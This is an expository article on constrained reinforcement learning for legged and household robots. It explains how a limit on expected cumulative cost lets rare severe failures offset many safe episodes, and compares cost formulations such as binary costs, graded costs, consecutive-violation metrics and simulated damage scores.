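# What an Expected Cumulative Cost Budget Permits on a Physical Robot

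## Constrained reinforcement learning on a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A training program scores the results of the machine's actions and shifts its behavior toward actions that have led to higher scores. Constrained reinforcement learning also assigns a separate numerical cost to harm or broken rules, and sets a limit on that cost. The limit matters more on a robot than in a video game, because a robot's mistakes wear down gears, bend legs and burn out motors. In the most common version, the limit applies to the total cost of a trial, averaged over many trials.

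### A legged robot learning to walk

A four-legged robot is learning to walk across a laboratory floor. Fifty times a second, its computer reads the joint angles and body tilt and sends each motor a new target angle. The rule that turns those readings into commands is the *policy*, usually a neural network. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to possible commands and the computer draws one according to those probabilities, so that the robot tries variations on what it already does.

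One trial is an *episode*. The robot starts from a standing position and walks for up to 10 seconds, or 500 control steps, and the episode ends early if it falls. After every step, the training program computes two numbers. The *reward* measures progress, such as the distance the robot moved forward during that step. The *cost* is 1 if the step was a *violation*, meaning that the robot broke a safety rule, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rule is that the body must not pitch more than 15 degrees forward or backward, or roll more than 30 degrees to either side. If the robot stumbles, spends 0.6 seconds (30 steps) beyond the tilt limit and then recovers, the episode's total cost is 30.

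The example closely follows a real experiment. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a Minitaur, a 7-kilogram quadruped with eight motors, directly on the hardware, at about 50 commands a second and with these same tilt limits. Tilt mattered because falls can damage the servo motors and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the trial itself. On flat ground the robot learned to walk forward and backward in an hour and a half, with about 60,000 steps for each direction. At 500 steps an episode, that would be only 120 episodes for each direction.

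A simpler way to discourage tilting would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated task in which a four-legged "ant" earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 ignored the boundary and accumulated massive costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. An engineer can search for a good weight in simulation by training repeatedly, but on hardware each attempt adds hours of wear, and Ha and colleagues considered such a search infeasible.

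With a constraint, the engineer sets a limit on cost and the algorithm sets the penalty weight. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) cites earlier work on legged robots in which explicit constraints produced controllers that were easier to interpret and tune than those trained with equivalent penalties, because the engineer states limits in physical units. Unlike a penalty weight of 3.7, "no more than half a second beyond the tilt limit per walk" is something a technician can discuss.

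### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states (the robot's posture and motion), actions (the motor commands), a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds a cost and a budget. The task is then to find the policy that solves

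$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d.$$

The symbols have these meanings for the walking robot:

- $\pi$ is the policy, and $\tau$ is one episode that the policy produces, with all its states and actions.
- $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, at most 500.
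- $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost of step $t$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. The sum multiplies the cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so a factor below 1 makes later steps count for less.
- $d$ is the cost budget.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

With $\gamma = 1$, the sum counts violations. A budget of $d = 25$ then allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or half a second out of ten seconds.

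Much theory, including that of Achiam and colleagues, takes $\gamma$ below 1 and sums costs over an infinite horizon. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks instead state the budget as an undiscounted total for the episode, and that the limit must be on the same scale as the sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that violates the rule on all 500 steps has a discounted cost of about 99, not 500. If an engineer chose a budget of 25 for the undiscounted total, applying it to the discounted sum would permit far more tilting than intended.

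The expected cost averages over three sources of randomness. The first is the start of the episode, because the robot never stands in quite the same pose after a reset and may face a different patch of floor. The second is the policy's own random choice of commands. The third is the physical world, where a foot may slip, a sensor may be noisy, or a motor may respond late. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, removed the second source when testing finished policies by always taking the policy's average action. A robot run that way has a different expected cost from the one measured during training, though the difference may often be small.

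The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is defined for one fixed policy, so it does not average over the course of training. Each update of the neural network makes a new policy with a new expected cost. The limit on the final policy therefore does not cover violations during learning.

A robot may have several costs at once, such as for tilt, motor torque and contact force, each with its own budget. The constrained quantity can also be an average instead of a total. *ECO* (2026), which applies constrained learning to humanoid walking, distinguishes limits on a discounted sum from limits on the average value per step, though both apply to expectations.

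### How training methods pursue the limit

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint back into a penalty but let the algorithm adjust its weight. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the policy tries to maximize expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds $d$. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current weight and correcting the weight according to

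$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_C-d)\bigr),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the mean cost measured in recent episodes and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose that the walking robot averages 40 violations per episode against a budget of 25, and that $\alpha$ is 0.01. The multiplier rises by 0.15, each unsafe step now takes more off the robot's score, and the next policy should tilt less. If the average then drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05 and the robot may take more risk again in exchange for speed. The theory behind this is fairly reassuring. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the result that, under Slater's condition (roughly, that some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget), the weighted problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. For neural networks the reassurance is weaker: Tetteh and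 Fleming stress that the Lagrangian is then an optimization mechanism and does not guarantee that the policy meets even the mean constraint.

Trust-region methods are designed to meet the limit at each update instead of correcting for violations afterward. The best-known is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures its mean cost. It also estimates how much more or less cost each sampled action leads to than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. It uses these estimates to predict the mean cost of slightly different policies, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within $d$. The candidates must also lie inside a "trust region", which means their action probabilities may differ only a little from the current ones. This restriction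 is needed because the data came from the current policy, and the predictions are less accurate for policies that differ more from it. If no policy in the region has a predicted cost within $d$, the program makes an update aimed only at lowering cost. The published algorithm approximates each of these steps because the exact calculation takes too much computation for a large network.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on simulated bodies that ranged from a moving point to a simple humanoid. CPO kept the mean cost close to the limit through most of training. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually, but its cost went above and below it on the way. In the ant's circle task, its cost spiked at around the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier was slow to adjust. Setting the multiplier very high at the start avoided violations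 in the simplest tasks but could badly hurt performance. In most of these tests, the researchers gave CPO a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

Ha and colleagues used a learned multiplier on their real robot but compared falls in simulation. With the multiplier, the simulated robot fell about 40 times before it walked well, compared with more than 100 times without any safety term. A fixed penalty of exactly the right size did even better, but the learned multiplier had the advantage of coming close without any tuning.

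Their formulation also shows how easily a limit on single steps turns into a limit on a sum. Their stated constraint required the expected tilt margin (the distance between the body's angle and the permitted maximum) to be nonnegative at every step. But their Lagrangian added up the margins over the whole episode under a single multiplier, so a long stretch of level walking can offset a short, severe tilt.

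Both approaches respond to an estimate of mean cost, though in different ways. The multiplier update depends on the episodes only through their mean cost minus the budget. As Tetteh and Fleming note, two policies with the same mean cost therefore have the same measured violation, even if their costs are spread differently across episodes. CPO uses more detail to predict the effect of an update, but it also compares a mean with $d$.

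### Why the expected form became standard

The main reason is that cost, in this form, has the same mathematical structure as reward. Both are numbers attached to steps, which the program adds up over an episode and averages over episodes. Reinforcement learning already had tools for such sums. One is the value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a given state. A cost value function does the same for cost, and obeys the same recursion:

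$$V_C(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\bigr].$$

The expected cost from here on equals the expected cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from the robot's next state onward. Policy gradients, which are used to adjust the network to raise expected reward, work equally well for lowering expected cost. They require only sampled episodes with recorded costs, not a physical model of how the robot stumbles.

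Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this affinity with standard reinforcement learning as one reason constraints on expected cumulative cost are popular. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus $\lambda$ times cost" is the value of the reward plus $\lambda$ times the value of the cost, where a negative $\lambda$ makes cost a penalty. A Lagrangian method can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm, almost unchanged, on the combined signal. Well before deep learning, Altman (1998) worked out the Lagrangian approach for expected total cost, with discounted cost as a special case, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

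Stricter constraints lose some of this convenience. For example, to limit the probability that an episode contains more than 25 violations, the state has to include a running count, because whether the next violation matters depends on how many have already happened. A constraint on the expected total needs no count. Achiam and colleagues search only policies that depend on the current state alone, which is justified because, under mild conditions, some optimal policy for the discounted CMDP is of that kind. This keeps the controller simple, but unless the robot's observations include its past violations, a robot with 60 violations so far in an episode chooses its next step just as a robot with none would in the same posture.

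Defining the cost can also be easy. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) chose a cost of 0 or 1 because users then need only detect a violation, not design a finer measure of harm.

Shared software and benchmarks then reinforced the habit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and presented *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. Wachi and colleagues' table of representative algorithms lists more than twenty for the expected cumulative constraint, but only two for a limit on total cost that must hold with probability one. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming still described the expected limit as the one that most methods impose.

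An expected cumulative cost budget can also be hard to meet in practice. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* argues that the usual methods need a separate value function for every constraint and that training becomes less stable as constraints are added.

Suppose, though, that training has gone well and the walking robot averages 20 violations per episode against its budget of 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this assurance as only statistical, because the formulation keeps expected cost below a threshold over many episodes and does not prohibit individual violations. The average does not show how the violations are distributed across episodes or what each one does to the legs and motors.

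## What averaging over episodes allows

Take a budget of 10 and three imaginary policies, each with a mean cost of exactly 10:

- Policy A costs 10 in every episode.
- Policy B costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%.
- Policy C costs 0 in 99.9% of episodes and 10,000 in the other 0.1%.

All three policies meet the budget. If cost counts control steps beyond the tilt limit, a robot running policy A exceeds the limit for a fifth of a second in every walk. Under policy B, nine walks in ten stay within the limit on average, and the tenth exceeds it for two seconds. Policy C requires a cost signal that assigns a very large number to some events, such as 10,000 to a snapped leg, because a walk has only 500 steps to count. A robot that walks 100 times a day would then snap a leg about once every ten days and incur no cost on its other walks.

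Because all three means equal the budget, the Lagrange multiplier does not change and does not push training from C to B or from B to A. In practice, the program estimates the mean from a sample of episodes, which can make the problem worse. With 20 episodes per update, 98% of the batches from policy C contain no bad episode. The measured mean is then 0, and the multiplier falls as it would for a robot that never did any harm.

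Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the point with policy B's numbers and a budget of 25. CPO showed a similar pattern in one of their simulated navigation tasks, with a mean cost of 19 but an average of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's lecture slides for a robot learning course at Seoul National University, shows two cost distributions with the same mean, one with more frequent failures.

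### What a limit on the mean rules out

A limit on the mean does exclude some policies. Let $X$ be the total cost of one episode, suppose that costs are never negative, and pick a level $k$. Episodes that reach $k$ contribute at least $k$ each to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X]\;\ge\;k\,P(X\ge k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(X\ge k)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{k}\;\le\;\frac{d}{k}.$$

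This is Markov's inequality. The bound is exact when the mean equals $d$ and every episode costs either 0 or $k$, as with policy B for $k=100$ and policy C for $k=10{,}000$. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing more about a policy than its mean. The table gives the share of episodes that cost at least $k$.

| Cost level $k$ | Most that a budget of 10 allows | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
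|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

When $k$ is no greater than $d$, the bound is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. It is 100% for $k=10$ and 200% for $k=5$. Policy A reaches 10 every time, so no bound below 100% is possible for these values of $k$. If 10 units in a single walk were enough to strip a gear, a budget of 10 would permit a stripped gear on every walk.

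The walking robot's budget is an average of 25 unsafe steps per walk, which is 5% of the 500 in the worst possible walk. The robot could therefore spend one walk in twenty entirely beyond the tilt limit and stay within budget, provided that the other nineteen had no unsafe steps.

An engineer can also use the inequality to choose a budget. A budget of 1 is enough to keep the chance of a cost of 100 or more at or below 1%. But that budget can be stricter than necessary, since it also excludes a robot that incurs a harmless cost of 2 in every episode. The inequality fails if costs can be negative, as with the summed tilt margins of Ha and colleagues.

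A limit on total cost does not make each action safe, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each step, based partly on the remaining budget.

### Why training tends to use up the budget

The gap between A and C would matter less if training usually ended well inside the budget, but it generally does not when riskier policies earn more reward. Suppose that a robot's current policy has a mean cost of 6 against a budget of 10, and that another policy earns more reward at a much higher cost. If the robot ran that other policy in a small enough fraction of its episodes, its mean reward would rise and its mean cost would stay below 10, so the current policy was not optimal. By the same argument, if some policy, whatever its cost, earns more reward than any policy within the budget, then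 every optimal policy has a mean cost of exactly $d$.

Lagrangian training heads the same way, because the multiplier keeps falling until the mean is back at $d$ or the multiplier reaches zero.

Suppose a robot has two gaits. The slow one earns a reward of 1 per episode at no cost, and the fast one earns 2 at a cost of 100. If the robot uses the fast gait in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, its mean reward is $1+p$ and its mean cost is $100p$. A budget of 10 on the mean cost limits $p to at most 0.1. Since reward rises with $p$, the best mixture uses the fast gait in 10% of episodes and earns 1.1 on average, 10% more than the slow gait alone. As with policy B, one episode in ten costs 100, which is ten times the budget, and the rest cost nothing.

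Whether the optimum looks more like policy A or B depends on which other gaits are available to the robot. If a medium gait that costs 10 in every episode earns 1.2, it beats the mixture, and the robot behaves like policy A. If it earns only 1.05, the mixture is better, and the robot behaves like policy B. A third option is a gait that usually costs nothing but has a one-in-a-thousand chance per episode of an accident costing 10,000. If it earned 1.3, it would beat both, and the robot would behave like policy C. The mixture and the two gaits have the same mean cost, so the choice between them depends on reward alone.

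The penalized score also cannot single out the mixture, whatever the multiplier. At $\lambda=0.01$, the fast gait's penalized score is $2-0.01\times100=1$, the same as the slow gait's. With a smaller multiplier the fast gait scores higher, and with a larger one the slow gait does. At exactly 0.01 every mixture scores the same, including running fast every time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, points out that even the perfect multiplier does not reduce the constrained problem to an ordinary one, because many of the policies that maximize the penalized score may not solve the original problem.

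When an algorithm always takes the best-scoring action under the current multiplier, training produces a long series of policies. The guarantee holds for a policy drawn at random from the whole series, but it may not hold for any single policy, as *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2023) describes.

### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

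The two gaits illustrate a general result. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy may have to randomize, but it needs to do so in at most $N$ places if there are $N$ constraints, and so in at most one place if there is a single budget. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 1999 and reissued in 2021. For episodes of fixed length, Zhou and colleagues credit this bound to Koole (1988) and Ross (1989).

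The proof uses linear programming. Let $q_h(x,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in state $x$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. The laws of motion also impose linear conditions, because the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of arriving there. The task is therefore to maximize a weighted sum under linear conditions. Such a problem has a solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of conditions. With $H$ steps and $S$ states, the laws of motion give $HS$ conditions and the budgets give $N$, so at most $HS+N$ of the probabilities are nonzero. Choosing one action for each state and step uses $HS$ of them, which leaves at most $N$ for additional actions.

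*The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) gives a version of the result closer to the two gaits. With one constraint, the robot can choose randomly, once at the start of the episode, between two deterministic policies that differ in just one state. A real robot's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so this result does not carry over directly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version that allows continuous actions but still requires a countable set of states.

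Zhou and colleagues also prove that for any policy that randomizes during an episode, there is a mixture of deterministic policies, with one drawn at the start of each episode, that reaches every state and takes every action with the same probability at each step as the original policy. The mixture therefore has the same expected reward and expected cost, although the costs of individual episodes can differ.

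Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the robot can be careful or hasty at each one. A careful step costs 0, a hasty step costs 1, and neither affects later steps. A robot that independently chooses to be hasty with probability 0.1 at each step has a mean cost of 10 per episode. Its cost is between 4 and 16 in about 97% of episodes, which is close to policy A. A robot that makes the choice once for the whole episode, with the same probability, has the costs of policy B.

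Few engineers would knowingly ship a robot that chooses at random whether to be careful. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises this objection for autonomous driving, on grounds of accountability and explainability. But even under a deterministic policy, good episodes can offset bad ones, because a robot's surroundings are random enough to produce both.

### How easy episodes pay for hard ones

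*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover also gets a sensor reading of tunnel A, which is right 80% of the time.

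If the reading indicates rocks, their probability rises to 80%, and the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy is deterministic and still sends the rover in. In the other half of runs, the reading indicates clear ground and the expected damage is only 2, so the average over all runs is still 5. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction" because in half of its runs the rover enters tunnel A after a reading that puts the expected damage above the limit, although a safe tunnel is available.

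The plan is also inconsistent over time. If the rover recalculated after the bad reading, with the same limit of 5, it would choose tunnel B. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rest of an optimal plan remains optimal from any state the robot reaches, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already shown that limits on expected frequencies can break this principle, while limits on each run do not.

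The starting position can have the same effect as the sensor reading. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a model with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An episode that starts on the right earns one safety point. In an episode that starts on the left, the policy can stay put and earn nothing, or move right, which earns one unit of reward but loses one safety point. The average number of safety points must not be negative.

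If every episode starts on the left, the only permitted policy is to stay. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, the best policy moves in a third of those that start on the left. If half start on the right, it moves in all of those that start on the left, even though the left-hand state is the same in all three cases.

For a walking robot, the right-hand state might be a smooth floor. If half of the trials start there and half on gravel, and the robot never tilts too far on the smooth floor, a budget of 25 unsafe steps per trial allows an average of 50 on gravel. A policy that uses this full allowance meets the budget, but an owner who runs the robot only on gravel will see twice the budgeted number of unsafe steps on average.

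### A two-action example

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the machine where it was, while going right ends the episode.

A policy that depends only on the current state amounts to a single number here, the probability $p$ of going left. The machine suffers $n$ units of damage if it goes left $n$ times and then right, so the total damage $X$ has a geometric distribution:

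$$P(X=n)=(1-p)\,p^{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}[X]=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Reward equals damage, so the best such policy has expected damage equal to the limit $c$. This gives $p=c/(1+c)$ and a mean reward of $c$.

With $c=5$, the machine goes left with probability 5/6. One episode in six has no damage, which is the most common outcome, and only 7% have exactly 5 units of damage. About a third of episodes, $(5/6)^6$ or 33.5%, have more than 5 units, and about 1% have 25 or more.

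Castellano and colleagues compare this with a limit that must hold with probability one, so that damage never exceeds 5. The best policy then goes left five times and ends the episode, with 5 units of damage and 5 of reward. Their histograms of damage per episode, drawn for several values of $c$, show that damage is always 5 under the strict policy but varies widely under the expected limit.

The expected limit does not require this spread, however. Going left exactly five times also has a mean damage of 5 and earns the same mean reward, so it solves the expected problem equally well. The spread arises because the search covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, so the machine cannot count its damage and stop at five. Under an expected limit, this restriction does not lower the best achievable mean reward, so a designer has no reason to give the machine a memory of past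 damage. Under the strict limit, the only memoryless policy that qualifies goes right immediately and earns nothing.

Tightening the expected limit can substitute for memory, but it sacrifices most of the reward. Reducing the share of episodes with more than 5 units of damage to 1% requires lowering $p$ to about 0.46. This corresponds to lowering the limit from 5 to about 0.87, a reduction of 83%, and the mean reward falls by the same percentage.

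In a second version of the example, going left does damage only 60% of the time. Under the strict policy, the machine keeps going left until it has taken 5 units of damage. Its reward now varies, but is never below 5 and averages 5/0.6, or about 8.3. The memoryless policy with $c=5$ has the same average reward but earns nothing in about 11% of episodes, so the strict limit makes the machine more dependable at its task here.

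### Harms that can be traded between episodes

For some costs, the average is the right thing to limit. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a limit on expected episode cost suitable for total energy consumption and overuse of resources, and a limit at every step necessary for avoiding accidents and damage. A limit on expected cost suits telecommunications because a network operator balances delay against power over a huge number of transmissions.

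Suppose policy A uses 10,000 watt-hours over 1,000 episodes, and policy B's total is usually within about 10% of that. Their electricity bills will then be nearly the same, regardless of which episodes used the energy.

For such costs, a cap on every episode can even prevent useful work without any benefit. Suppose a delivery robot uses 18 watt-hours on a hilly route and 2 on a flat one. An average limit of 10 watt-hours per trip lets it serve both routes equally often, but a cap of 10 on each trip would leave customers on the hilly route without deliveries. The low energy use on flat trips offsets the high use on hilly ones, much as the clear readings offset the rocky ones in the cave, but here this does no harm.

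Uncertainty is another reason not to impose strict limits everywhere. Ho and colleagues criticize expected limits, but they also think that banning every possible violation may be too conservative when a robot cannot be sure what lies ahead. Under such a ban, a rover could not enter a tunnel if there were even a 1% chance of rocks. They propose keeping the limit on expected cost but applying it again at every decision, taking into account the cost expected so far.

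Even energy use can be traded between episodes only up to a point. If the battery holds 50 watt-hours, policy B strands the robot on one trip in ten, however low its average energy use. The observed average also needs enough episodes to approach the expected value. Over 1,000 episodes, policy C's total cost is 0 with probability 37%, 10,000 with probability 37%, and 20,000 or more with probability 26%. A company with a thousand such robots could plan around a mean of 10 per episode, but someone running one robot for 1,000 episodes will see an average of 0, 10, or at least 20.

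## How the cost signal and the discount weigh each violation

A watt-hour saved on one trip offsets a watt-hour used on another, but tilts, scrapes and falls have no common unit, so the engineer who writes the cost function has to supply one. If a scrape has a cost of 1 and a fall has a cost of 50, fifty scrapes count the same as one fall toward a budget on their sum, and training will trade one for the other whenever that earns more reward. The discount factor then changes these relative weights depending on when in the episode each event happens.

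### Costs of 0 or 1

The simplest cost function assigns a cost of 1 to any unsafe step. *Safety Gym* does this by default, so a step in which a simulated robot brushes a fragile vase has the same cost as one in which it knocks the vase across the room. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues also merged all kinds of violation into one signal, so a step in which the robot touches a vase while standing in a forbidden zone still has a cost of 1. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming took from *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to *Safety Gym*, the costs for different kinds of violation are added together, so the same step has a cost of 2 if both kinds count.

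Under such a cost, a fall can add less to the total than a stumble from which the robot recovers. Suppose the walking robot trips, pitches past 15 degrees and hits the floor 8 steps later, which ends the episode. The fall adds 8 to the total. A 30-step stumble adds 30, though it may do no damage.

A fall adds little to the total cost because no further steps are counted after it. If a robot with a poor gait would otherwise spend another 100 steps beyond the limit, falling at once lowers the total by about 90. The robot also loses the reward for the rest of the walk, which usually makes falling worse overall, but the constraint by itself favors the fall. An engineer can remove this incentive by adding a cost of 1 for every step that remains after a fall, so that a fall at step 200 of 500 adds 300 to the total.

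Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, point out that early termination can make summed cost look low, but their main concern is how violations are grouped in time. Thirty steps beyond the tilt limit, each lasting a fiftieth of a second, add 30 to the total whether they are scattered, as a slightly bouncy gait might produce, or consecutive, as in a stumble.

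Eckel and colleagues propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which is the length of the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over episodes. They contrast behaviors with similar total cost whose longest stretches are 8 and 3 steps, and show that training runs with equal cost per step can differ in EMCC.

EMCC suits harms that need time to develop, such as a loss of balance or an overheating motor. It ignores the size of a violation, so a crushing impact that lasts one step scores 1. A single safe step also resets the count. A robot that tilts for 15 steps, levels out for one and tilts for 15 more scores 15, half the score of a robot that tilts for 30 steps straight. Because EMCC is a mean over episodes, a run of 100 unsafe steps in every tenth episode gives the same value as a run of 10 in every episode.

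### Costs that grow with the violation

The cost has to depend on magnitude to distinguish a touch from a crushing impact. If the force at a robot's foot is limited to 100 newtons, for example, a landing at 110 newtons and one at 1,000 both exceed the limit for one step.

| Cost of a step above the limit | Landing at 110 N | Landing at 1,000 N | Light landings that cost as much as one heavy landing |
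|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newtons above the limit | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Square of the newtons above the limit | 100 | 810,000 | 8,100 |

The budget permits very different behavior in the three cases, although the safety rule is the same. The most accurate rate depends on the part, and for a gear, fatigue laws can help to choose it. But with steeper costs, the budget can no longer be read simply as a number of unsafe steps, and a few extreme landings can dominate the measured mean, which makes it a noisier guide for training.

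Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, grade violations without a cost budget. When a simulated robot exceeds a limit, their training program scales down all reward from that step onward, as if the episode had some chance of ending there. The simulated robot keeps walking, so it can still learn to recover. The chance of termination is

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

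where $v_i$ is the amount by which the step exceeds limit $i$, $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is a cap that the engineer chooses. With a cap of 0.25, an excess torque half as large as the recent maximum reduces the remaining reward by 12.5%.

Because the scale is relative, the same excess torque draws a larger penalty late in training, when large violations are rare, than early on. The penalty at each step depends only on the worst violation, so a robot that breaks two rules at once is penalized for only one. The caps reflect a judgment of how severe each type of violation is. Chane-Sane and colleagues set them to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces, and raised the caps for torque, joint speed and most other limits from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

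On flat ground in simulation, the resulting policies exceeded the torque limit at some joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rival constrained method, and earned more reward. The 0.5% is again a share of time and doesn't measure how far the torque exceeded the limit, even though the training penalty depended on that amount. When every limit had a cap of 1, the robot earned no reward. The researchers also ran their policies on a real Solo-12 quadruped over stairs, a slope and a high platform.

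### A damage signal for household robots

In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) go further and try to measure the damage to a cracked bottle, a scorched toy and a wet laptop on one scale. Their software runs on top of two existing robot simulators and gives every object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100. Each object has one or more links (rigid parts), and its health equals that of the link with the lowest health.

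For mechanical damage, the program looks at the contact forces on a link at every physics step. It adds up the components that lie along the link's acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which are large in a collision or a drop. It also adds up the remaining components, $F_\perp$, which are large when something squeezes a link that cannot move. The damage for that step is

$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max\bigl(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-\mathcal{E},\;0\bigr).$$

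The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for objects that react differently to the two kinds of force. A paper cup, for example, usually survives a drop better than a squeeze. The threshold $\mathcal{E}$ is the load that the link can take without harm, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows beyond it. Fragile objects have a low threshold and a large $\Lambda$. Heat, cold and liquids also have a tolerated range and a rate of damage outside it, though only one of the two simulators models them.

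The formula still counts a brief heavy load and a longer, lighter one as equal damage. With a threshold of 50 and $\Lambda=0.1$, one step at a load of 150 does 10 points of damage, and so do ten steps at a load of 60. A wine glass might break under the first load but survive the second indefinitely. The values of $\Lambda$ set for each object and source of damage also determine how much water spilled on a laptop equals one knock to a bottle. Users have to enter these parameters by hand, which Balaji and colleagues name as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the formulas only approximate fracture, burning and the behavior of liquids.

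The cost signal measures damage that success rates do not include. NVIDIA's GR00T, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into robot motion, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of 30 attempts but did so without damage in only 4%.

For reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues used a penalty instead of a budget, subtracting a fixed multiple of the damage from the task reward. They counted a trial as safe if the robot completed the task and every object kept more than 95 points of health. A policy trained from scratch with the penalty placed a plate safely in over 80% of trials, compared with almost none for a policy trained on the task reward alone. Further training with the penalty raised the share of safe trials from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf.

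They also tested a real Franka Panda arm on two tasks, shelving the cereal box near fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. The policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations in the simulator. One set learned from demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health values. For the other set, the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Over 20 trials each, unsafe behavior fell from 75% with the first set to 15% with the second, while the task completion rate stayed about the same, at 70% and 75%.

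That is a large difference, even for 20 trials, and it suggests that the simulated damage separates careless handling from careful handling quite well. It is weaker evidence about the damage scale. A real bottle has no health reading, so the researchers judged safety by watching for toppled objects and spills, and they did not test whether 10 points of damage is twice as bad as 5.

### Credit for safe steps

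In *OOPSIEVERSE*, damage is never negative, so gentle handling cannot restore an object's health. With a signed cost, safe steps earn credit that can pay for unsafe ones, as with the summed tilt margins of Ha and colleagues. For the walking robot's tilt limits, the margin at each step is

$$m=\min\bigl(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\;30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\bigr).$$

The margin is positive within the limits and negative beyond them. Suppose the cost of a step is $-m$ and the total over the episode must be at most 0. An upright robot has a margin of 15 at every step, while a robot pitched forward by 90 degrees has a margin of −75. Five upright steps, or a tenth of a second of normal walking, therefore offset one step in that position.

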